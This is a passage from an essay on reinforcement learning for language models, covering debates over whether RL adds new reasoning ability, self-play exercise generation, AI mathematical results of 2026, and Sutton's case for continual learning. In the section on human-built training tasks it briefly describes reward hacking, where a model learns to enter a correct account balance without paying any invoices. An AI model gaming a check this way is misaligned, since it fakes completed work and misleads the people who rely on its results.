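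Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL methods make a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce. They attribute this to the prior the model learned in pretraining. Most attempts that stray far from that prior are nonsense and receive no reward, so training pushes the model back toward familiar approaches.

Their training table suggests that repeating the same problems also caused some of the narrowing. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps make about 29 passes through the same 2,000 problems, compared with 1.6 passes for R1-Zero. After step 150, the pass@1 score rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones. Much of the late training therefore taught the model about those particular problems, and a larger set might have caused less narrowing.

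### The replies

Nvidia researchers tested longer training in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks, including logic puzzles, and regularly reset its reference copy, as DeepSeek had done. The trained model solved some problems that the original model couldn't, no matter how many attempts it got.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that the answer depends on the task and the model's size. On the AIME, a 7-billion-parameter model fell behind its starting version when both got many attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but a 32-billion-parameter model always stayed ahead. On Zebra puzzles, which give clues for working out who lives in which house, both sizes outperformed their starting versions even with many attempts, possibly because pretraining text contains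 fewer such puzzles. Yue and colleagues had seen a different 32-billion-parameter model lose its lead on the AIME, so the training recipe probably matters too. Pass@k also depends on settings such as how randomly the model picks tokens.

Another reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), counts an attempt as correct only if its reasoning is valid and its answer is correct. By this stricter measure, RL helped at every number of attempts up to 1,024. This fits poorly with what Yue and colleagues found when they read solutions by hand, but they could read only a few.

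Researchers sometimes disagree about what the same numbers mean. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through RL on school mathematics. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They argue that the knowledge was already in the model, and for most problems it clearly was. But the share of problems the model couldn't solve in 256 attempts fell from 5.5% to 3.1%, which would count as a small gain in ability by Yue and colleagues' standard.

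Studies of the models' internals haven't settled the question. Bangera and Gupta trained probes to detect reasoning mistakes from a model's internal activity, and the probes worked about equally well throughout training. They infer that the model never developed a clearer representation of what a mistake is. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), however, identifies 13 internal features that play no measurable part in reasoning early in RL but a clear part by the end. These features could still be a more convenient form of something the model already knew.

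Both camps accept that a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey that calls the debate unresolved, cites a formal proof that common RL methods can't make progress when the starting model never produces a correct answer.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a way around this. They gave a model 256 attempts at each problem to find those it barely solved or narrowly failed to solve. A teacher then supplied structured solutions to only 20 of these problems, and the model trained on them before RL. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than before training across five models, whereas ordinary RL had lowered it by 0.5 points.

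So a few dozen well-chosen examples can help a model learn to solve problems that it can't learn to solve through RL alone. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a small model gained new abilities by imitating a stronger model's solutions. But the stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had learned to reason partly through RL, so the experiment doesn't show whether those abilities originally came from pretraining or RL.

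### Combining skills

The line between ability and reliability is also less clear than the dispute suggests, because long solutions consist of many steps. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly fail. If RL on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model will solve the whole problem 36% of the time. Every step was already within its ability, but by the pass@256 standard it can now solve a new problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that RL improves solvable sub-tasks and so builds solutions the original model did not have.

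Experiments with simple puzzles support this up to a point. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 36, one answer is (5 + 7) × 3, which nests an addition inside a multiplication. Models trained with RL solved puzzles with more numbers than they had practiced on and arranged calculations in ways that were new to them.

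But a model may need some experience of combining skills before RL can improve it. *Select and Improve* (2026) used algebra problems with several parts, each using the result of the one before. When the model had trained on example answers to two-part problems, RL extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. When the model had trained only on separate parts, RL on the longer problems brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part.

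*OMEGA* (2025) reports worse results. After RL, models often solved over 69% of problems that needed a single mathematical skill, but usually failed at problems that required combining two such skills. Accuracy stayed near zero in most cases when the familiar method no longer worked and the problem required a new strategy.

In these studies, RL makes skills more reliable and often extends them to longer problems, but there is little sign that it produces entirely new strategies. All of the studies use small models and modest amounts of training by the standards of late 2026. The leading companies do far more RL but don't release the pre-RL versions of their best models, so outside researchers can't repeat the comparison on those models.

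### A model that sets its own problems

R1-Zero found its own solutions but still needed questions with known answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed the need to supply them. In its system, one language model both invents programming exercises and solves them. The system checks the results by running the code in Python.

Each exercise involves a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out whichever is missing. For example, if the program reverses a word and the input is "star", the model predicts the output, "rats". If the model is given the program and "rats", it looks for an input that would produce that output. If it is given several examples of inputs and outputs, it writes the program.

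To stop the model from inventing useless exercises, the researchers gave it a larger reward for inventing exercises it found harder to solve. If the model solves a share s of its attempts at an exercise, the reward is 1 − s, but there is no reward for exercises it always or never solves. An exercise it solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one it solves in six earns 0.25. The exercises can therefore get harder as the model improves, much as a Go program's opponent gets stronger in self-play.

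A 7-billion-parameter coding model gained an average of 15.2 points on mathematics tests this way, although it had practiced only on programs. Coding models trained with RL on expert-chosen problems had gained 0.65 points in mathematics. The system's average score across mathematics and programming was 1.8 points higher than that of earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples. Larger models improved more, gaining 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters and 13.2 with 14 billion.

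The paper's title refers only to the RL stage. The models had already learned from human text and code, and people designed the three kinds of exercise and the rule for rewarding them. But people did this design work once, and after that more compute produced more exercises as well as more attempts at them. This is the closest language models have come to AlphaGo Zero's arrangement, though it is limited to exercises that Python can check.

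### People still make many of the tasks

AI companies meanwhile keep buying tasks from people, and the largest have reportedly considered spending billions of dollars on experts and training environments.

An environment for training a model to do bookkeeping might include accounting software, a folder of invoices, an instruction to pay the correct ones, and a program that checks the accounts afterward. Someone has to build each part, and a flawed checking program can reward the wrong behavior. If it checks only the final balance, the model may learn to type in the right balance without paying anyone. DeepSeek's researchers used fixed rules to reward R1-Zero's reasoning because they had seen models exploit weaknesses in learned reward models during long training.

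Compute lets developers get more training out of this human work. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps and went through its set of questions 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 questions and roughly 26 attempts at each. A developer could pay for more attempts without writing another question. But once a model solves a question every time, further attempts teach it nothing, so a better model needs harder questions. This helps explain why companies buy more expert work as their models improve.

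Developers may not spend all the money they reportedly plan to, and the companies that sell this work have an interest in predicting more of it. The plans are still good evidence that developers expect to need people for some years, though they are weak evidence that RL will always need them.

Whether such tasks build in human knowledge depends on what the check contains. A program that tests whether the accounts balance is like the rules of Go, because it defines success but leaves the model to find the method. An attorney's list of points that a good contract should cover, by contrast, already describes much of the solution. Silver and Sutton would describe a reward based on that list as prejudgement, and it gives a model little incentive to discover a better kind of contract.

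### The mathematics of 2026

The strongest evidence that AI can go beyond what people have written comes from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Only 21% were counterexamples, which disprove a general claim with a single case, so the model was not mainly searching for exceptions.

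On November 24, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which means that the fastest possible method for multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 operations. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that outside researchers have re-proved the faster method behind the result, and that OpenAI's paper comes with a computer-checkable formalization of the exponent. Many researchers had expected the answer to be 2, so the result is hard to describe as a repetition of expert opinion.

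The most famous result came on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines long in the formal language Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

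djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, puts these results in historical context. Of the 100 open problems that mathematical papers mention most often, 32 fell in six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

None of these proofs appeared in any training text, so the models were not limited to theorems people had already proved. Human knowledge still went into the proofs. People had stated the problems, and *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a number theorist who said that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But a human mathematician would also have relied on that work. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) credits the OpenAI papers with "clever new ideas" that people have yet to understand.

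Human guidance explains some of the achievement. In a *Quanta Magazine* article that Torres summarizes, Konstantin Kakaes notes that Alpöge's work with Claude took months of expert guidance, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Alpöge has said he steered the approach until near the end, when Claude pulled far ahead of him. The Riemann proof is therefore weak evidence of what a model can do alone. The October results are better evidence, though the model produced results on only about 9% of the problems it received.

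The length of the Riemann proof may not be evidence that Claude reasons in the non-human way Silver and Sutton expected of future agents. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports Alpöge's admission that he had made the proof long partly as a joke and that most of it was probably unnecessary. A version with 76,000 lines appeared within a week.

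It is harder to say how much of this success comes from RL, because the companies haven't published how they trained these models, and OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of its proofs. Pretraining, RL and the computing used on each problem could all have contributed. The results do support the combination that Patel defended, in which a model starts from human text and then improves by other means.

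The 2026 results are more awkward for Sutton, but they fit part of his argument well. He and Silver had named new theorems as something that existing human data can't contain, and had treated AlphaProof as a sign that learning from experience was beginning. The results fit badly, however, with his description of large language models as a dead end, since models of that family found the proofs. He can still point to the distinction he drew for Patel between mathematics and the physical world.

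Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, draws a different boundary. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", in a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That would include AI research and much of programming and engineering. It would exclude tasks such as writing, for which Guo and colleagues could find no reliable reward. They used human-annotated examples for those tasks and kept the RL short.

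Many practical goals take a long time to test. R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million attempts, which a computer could check almost immediately. If each attempt were instead a 12-week exercise program for one person, the same number of attempts would take about 1.2 million person-years, and illness or a change of job would make many of the results harder to interpret. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that real-world trials take time and suggest that this could slow AI's self-improvement. They propose to address this partly by having agents build world models and try out plans in them first, so that they learn more from each real attempt.

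## Must an AI system keep learning after training?

An agent that plans with its own world model has to correct that model when its predictions turn out wrong. Deployed language models don't do this. When Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital suggested in August 2026 that chatbots learn by storing memories about their users, Sutton answered, "Their weights never change," referring to the parameters that training adjusts. He finds the term "continual learning" odd because he thinks all learning is continual.

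His co-founder Khurram Javed described the disagreement more narrowly in the same interview. He objects to the model no longer learning after training, but doesn't mind how much pretraining or post-training a developer does first.

### Compute that teaches the model nothing

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel connects this objection to the bitter lesson, because a deployed model uses a great deal of compute without learning anything from it. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel (2026) estimates that 30% to 50% of an AI company's compute goes to running models for users.

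Measured only by the quantity of compute, the loss from not learning after training is modest. If half of all compute serves users, using it for learning as well could at most double the compute used for learning. Training compute has recently grown 4.3-fold a year, a rate at which it doubles in under six months anyway. Learning from a token also takes about three times as much computation as producing one, so the extra learning would require additional compute.

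Patel's stronger point is that some information is available only once a model is in use, such as a particular company's problems and the mistakes the model makes there. He compares today's models, which miss this information, to a brilliant graduate student who gets more and more case studies but never an internship.

Patel also argues that RL requires tasks the system can repeat many times, as well as an automatic check. A thousand agents can try to fix the same bug in identical copies of a program, but Amazon would block them if they all tried the same checkout on its site. He thinks this partly explains why, as of June 2026, models had improved more slowly at operating computers than at programming. Developers can build copies of popular websites, but nobody can rerun an election or a court case, so a system would have to learn such work from very few attempts.

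### The big world hypothesis

The big world hypothesis, which Javed and Sutton also use to argue against synthetic data, is that the world is far more complex than any agent. Cole (2026) explains in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* that this implies no model can learn everything in advance. Sutton's main reason is that the world contains many other agents. Two equally complex systems can't each hold a complete model of the other, so both have to approximate. An approximation that works in one part of the world may work badly in another, so the agent has to keep adjusting as it moves around.

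Suppose a forecasting program can store only one number, its prediction of tomorrow's temperature. It alternates between 100 days in a town where the temperature is always 0°C and 100 days in a town where it is always 20°C. If the developer freezes the number, the average error is at least 10 degrees, whatever its value. If the program instead moves its forecast halfway toward each day's actual temperature, its errors after each change of town are 20, 10, 5, 2.5 degrees and so on, which add up to about 40 over the 100 days, an average of 0.4.

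Freezing does so much harm here because the program is tiny. A program with room for two numbers and a way to distinguish the towns could stop learning and make no errors. A language model resembles this larger program because it stores a great deal and can often infer its situation from the prompt. Javed and Sutton are surely right that no model can contain everything, but a model's weights have to change only if it meets important situations that it can't handle by combining what it has already learned with information in the prompt.

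Javed gives the example of people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are, and at first can't walk. Over two or three years, they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. Their brains replace a way of walking that had worked for decades, and Javed wants AI systems to be able to make the same kind of change.

### Sutton's design for a learning agent

Sutton calls his proposed design OaK, short for Options and Knowledge. *The OaK Architecture*, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's summary of a talk by Sutton, describes it as model-based RL, in which an agent learns to predict the results of its actions and uses the predictions to plan. Every part of OaK learns continually, and the agent keeps inventing its own abstractions in five steps.

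| Step | What the agent does | Example for a kitchen robot |
|---|---|---|
| Feature construction | Picks out a property of its situation | The kettle is full |
| Subtask | Makes that property a goal | Get the kettle full |
| Option | Learns a way of reaching the goal, and when to stop | Carry the kettle to the tap and run the water until it is full |
| Model | Learns to predict what the option leads to | It takes 20 seconds and works 95% of the time |
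| Planning | Uses the models to compare options | Choose between two taps |

To plan, the agent estimates the value of each option as

value of option = expected reward along the way + sum of (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome)

Suppose the robot earns 80 points for a full kettle and none for failure, and loses 1 point per second. The kitchen tap takes 20 seconds and works 95% of the time, so its value is 0.95 × 80 − 20, or 56. A bathroom tap that takes 10 seconds but works only 60% of the time has a value of 38. The robot can therefore choose the kitchen tap without trying either one or predicting every small movement of its arm.

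The robot learns these models from its own experience. In the interview with Patel, Sutton described experience as a stream of sensations, actions and rewards, and knowledge as claims about that stream. The agent can test each claim against what happens next. If the robot expects a trip to the tap to take 20 seconds and it takes 30, a step size of 0.1 raises its prediction to 21 seconds.

In OaK, each weight has its own step size, which the agent also learns. If a weight's errors keep pointing in the same direction, a larger step would have helped, so the agent increases the step size. If the errors alternate between too high and too low, they are probably noise, so the agent reduces it. Sutton published one such method, IDBD, in 1992. He told Sequoia Capital that these step sizes would also protect old knowledge, because most weights would barely move when the agent learned something new.

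Sutton said in the same conversation that no existing system had learned a model and then planned with it, though he allowed that someone might find a counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero is one, since it did this for Atari games. Javed's narrower claim, that no system plans this way with abstractions it discovered itself, is harder to refute. It also applies to OaK. Amii's summary outlines OaK and cites separate research that contributes to it, so OaK is still a plan for a system and has no test scores.

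### Networks that lose the ability to learn

When ordinary neural networks keep learning, new training destroys what they learned earlier (catastrophic forgetting), and they gradually become worse at learning anything new (loss of plasticity).

Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated loss of plasticity in *Nature* in 2024. They made a long sequence of small tasks from ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. In each task, a network trained on 1,200 small images to tell two kinds of object apart, and the researchers tested it on 200 others. It then moved on to a new pair, keeping most of its weights. A thousand kinds of object give 499,500 possible pairs, so the tasks wouldn't run out.

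On early tasks, the network classified about 89% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, this had fallen to about 77%, roughly what a linear model achieves, although the later tasks were no harder. The team saw a similar decline in a simulated ant-like robot, which learned to walk while the friction of the floor kept changing.

A network begins with random weights, and this variety gives training many different units (artificial neurons) to build on. Over a long sequence of tasks, some units stop responding to anything and others become redundant. The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding new random units. It estimates each unit's usefulness from a running average of

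|unit's output| × sum of |weights leading out of the unit|

The algorithm replaces the least useful units at a low, steady rate. In a layer of 1,000 units, a replacement rate of 1 in 10,000 per step replaces one unit every ten steps. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb the network's output, and the algorithm protects it from replacement for a while. With this change, the network kept learning well over thousands of tasks.

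Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" by combining learned step sizes with continual backpropagation. The ImageNet experiment doesn't test that claim, because it measured how well the network learned each new pair, not how well it remembered old ones. The networks were also tiny compared with language models, which go through only a few training stages and clearly still learn in the last one.

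In 2024 Clare Lyle and colleagues at DeepMind reported that combining two standard techniques, normalizing the signals inside a network and penalizing large weights, also prevents much of the loss. Mohamed Elsayed and colleagues at the University of Alberta trained RL agents on each moment of experience once, without storing it. On several standard tests, these agents learned about as efficiently as agents that replay stored data, a method that had long been much more reliable. This supports Sutton's view that a system can learn from a single stream of experience, though the tests covered only games and simulated robots.

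### Learning inside the context window

Defenders of language models reply that a model can adapt without changing its weights. Patel pointed out to Sutton that a model working on a math problem may abandon a failing approach and try another. Its context window, the text it can take into account at once, works as a temporary memory. Some optimists Patel describes hope to make the window long enough to hold an employee's first six months at a company.

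The memory that a long context requires is a serious obstacle. Patel gives the example of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. It stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results for each token in its context, so a context of a million tokens would take 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model itself. Its weights hold only about 0.075 bits per token of pretraining text, about 35 million times less than the context stores per token.

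Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours. Patel estimates that an hour of video takes about a million tokens, so recording all 1,000 hours would require a billion tokens and 320 terabytes. Written records would take far less, and newer designs compress the context or have the model consult only part of it. Patel doesn't consider the architecture the main bottleneck. But he thinks people learn by keeping the useful lessons from their experience, which a perfect transcript doesn't do.

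Many chatbots also save written notes and read them in later conversations. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by having each student try it once and leave notes for the next beginner. The objection is good for skills that take practice but weaker for facts, since a note that a client wants invoices in euros can work well.

### Getting experience into the weights

Some companies already update their models with data from users. Cursor, a programming tool, has a model called Tab that suggests edits and learns from whether people accept them. Patel says it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Javed counts this as continual learning but considers it inefficient, because the company combines data from many users into one update. When a user wants to teach the model something specific, their input has to compete with everyone else's data.

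In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel suggested letting a model fine-tune itself through a tool call. When a problem didn't fit in the context window, the model would choose or write training material and train on it. RL would reward the model when this helped solve the problem, so it would learn how to teach itself.

In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT built SEAL, in which a model with 7 billion parameters read a passage, wrote its own study notes and fine-tuned itself on them. They used reinforcement learning to reward notes that helped the model answer questions afterward without the passage.

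| Training before the questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and SEAL's own notes | 47.0% |

Training on the raw text barely helped, so what the model wrote mattered a lot. But as SEAL learned from more passages in a row, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta reported a way to reduce forgetting when a model learns new facts. They gave a model a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots it used unusually heavily when processing a new fact. Ordinary fine-tuning on new facts lowered the model's score on a set of older questions by 89%. Updating only the selected slots taught it the new facts equally well and lowered the score by 11%. That is a big improvement, but a similar loss with every round of training would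 soon add up.

By June 2026, Patel had moved on to on-policy self-distillation. Here the teacher is the model with a long work session in its context, and the student is the same model without that context. Suppose the model learned during the session that one company requires two signatures on invoices over $5,000. For a $6,000 invoice, the teacher might give "ask for a second signature" a probability of 95%, and the student 5%. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, so the rule ends up in the weights.

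The method needs no automatic check on the work, gives the model something to learn at every token, and avoids making it memorize the whole session. Its success depends on the teacher having drawn the right lesson, since a mistaken belief would pass into the weights just as easily. In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reported that a model trained this way could learn several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones. That is far fewer than the thousands of tasks in Dohare's experiment, and fewer still than a career would require.

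Patel also proposes a more speculative method he calls dreaming, in which a model would build simulations of its work and practice in them. His precedent is EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero. He thinks that after two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, EfficientZero would probably beat a person who had played for the same time, because it plays dozens of imagined games for each real step. Javed also wants agents to learn from simulators they make themselves. But an office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

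### How many bits are in a reward?

Patel argues that a reward at the end of a long episode carries very little information. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward conveys on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information.

| Chance of success | Information in one reward |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits |

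For comparison, Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.974 converts to 2.85 bits per token in base 2. Pretraining on 10,000 tokens therefore supplies about 28,500 bits, while an RL attempt of the same length supplies at most one. Toby Ord makes a similar comparison in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining, and notes that the hardest RL tasks may take a million tokens to supply one bit.

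The comparison overstates pretraining's advantage. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, about 2.62 of the 2.85 bits are randomness that no model could predict, such as which of two equally good words a writer chose. That leaves roughly 0.23 bits per token to learn, or 2,300 bits over 10,000 tokens, so the gap is smaller but still enormous.

However, reinforcement learning can improve a model a lot with little information. It made DeepSeek's R1-Zero about five times as accurate on the AIME, a math competition, even though the model's 5.3 million attempts provided at most 5.3 million bits of information about success, less than a megabyte. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens had provided about 40 trillion bits.

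Millidge (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, explains that RL can work with so little information because every bit of reward concerns success, while most of the information in pretraining concerns details that don't affect whether the model can do a given task. Millidge points out that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts gives it far more information than RL does but works less well. Ord suspects that because RL provides so little information, models improve greatly at the tasks they practice but little at others.

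Millidge agrees with Patel that so few bits are enough only when the model is already close to succeeding. This is another reason to start from human text or another equally rich source.

Sutton's agent would also learn from everything it observes. Suppose a robot works for eight hours and at the end learns only whether its employer was satisfied, which gives it at most one bit of information. If it also makes one prediction a second and learns a tenth of a bit from each, it gains another 2,880 bits. Patel recognizes that OaK's model of the world is meant to learn in this way. His calculation is therefore a stronger objection to RL that relies on a final reward alone, including much of what AI companies do now, than to Sutton's proposal. But observations can also be full of useless detail, such as the movement of leaves outside a window, and OaK's agent would have to discover which features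 matter.

### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak Lab. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Sutton's announcement that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas. The company's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans using 20 watts, the power a human brain uses.

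Javed admits that this is impossible today, since just storing that many parameters would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton reasons that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so an agent that needs 2,000 watts now would need 20 by then. If efficiency doubles only every two years, the agent would still need about 63 watts.

In November 2026 Javed announced that Sequoia Capital, Radical Ventures and Amplify Partners had jointly led an investment in Oak Lab. The investors haven't disclosed the amount, according to Cole (2026), in *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital*. (Sutton mentioned in his August interview with Sequoia that he had talked to the firm about investing that day.)

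David Silver has also started a company, the London-based Ineffable Intelligence. A Chinese trade-press article, *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战* (钟, 2026), describes it as a bet on a similar approach. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Silver was seeking to raise about $1 billion for it.

Some investors take the approach seriously enough to fund it, but their money isn't evidence that it works. Sutton described what Oak Lab had in August as "a vision and inklings", and he hoped for a much better generation of continual deep learning within a couple of years. Javed expects results to get worse before they get better, and he thinks large AI companies can't accept that because they are locked into their products. He may be right, but if early results are expected to be poor, they wouldn't count against Oak Lab, and outsiders may have to wait years for a fair test.

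Javed also doubts that anyone can simply add the new algorithms to an existing language model. The algorithms learn how to learn during training, so a developer would have to train a new model with them from the beginning. The developer could still train on human text but would have to give up its investment in the old model.

### Patel changes his forecast

Patel agreed with Sutton that continual learning is important long before he agreed with him about much else. In Patel (2025), *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he predicted that AI companies would release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that human-level continual learning could take another five to ten years. He expected AI to be able to automate 95% of knowledge work within a decade or two.

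Patel gave the example of a biologist who had to decide whether dots on a slide were macrophages, a kind of immune cell. A developer could train a model to do this, but the biologist's next task would be different, and so would the slides in the next laboratory. He took AI companies' spending on training models to use particular programs, such as Excel, as a sign that they didn't expect models to learn on the job soon.

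Some people thought that automated AI researchers would work out how to build continual learning. Patel called this "super implausible", since those researchers would lack a basic ability that every child has.

Eleven months later, he had accepted a version of that argument. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months. He predicts that it will then match the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. He was impressed by how quickly models had gone from struggling with high school math contests in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He argues that AI research has many similarly well-defined goals, such as lowering a model's loss on text it hasn't seen.

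In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published on November 24, Patel (2026) repeats that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. He says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He still sees continual learning as a major gap, but he no longer expects it to hold up progress for a decade, because he thinks automated researchers will close it.

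The mathematical results of 2026 do weaken his earlier objection. Models whose weights stay fixed in use solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so a system that can't learn like a child may still be able to discover how to build one that can. It is less certain that AI research is as easy to check as a proof. Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that most of the work lies in defining measures that a system can't exploit. Patel suggests measuring how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen. That would be a fast test of learning from little experience, but a few hours of play could miss failures in a method meant to stay reliable through years of work.

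If Patel's forecast is right, language models could reach human-level ability before Oak Lab does and still be replaced later. In his essay on the Sutton interview, he wrote that the systems these models went on to build would almost certainly follow Sutton's vision.
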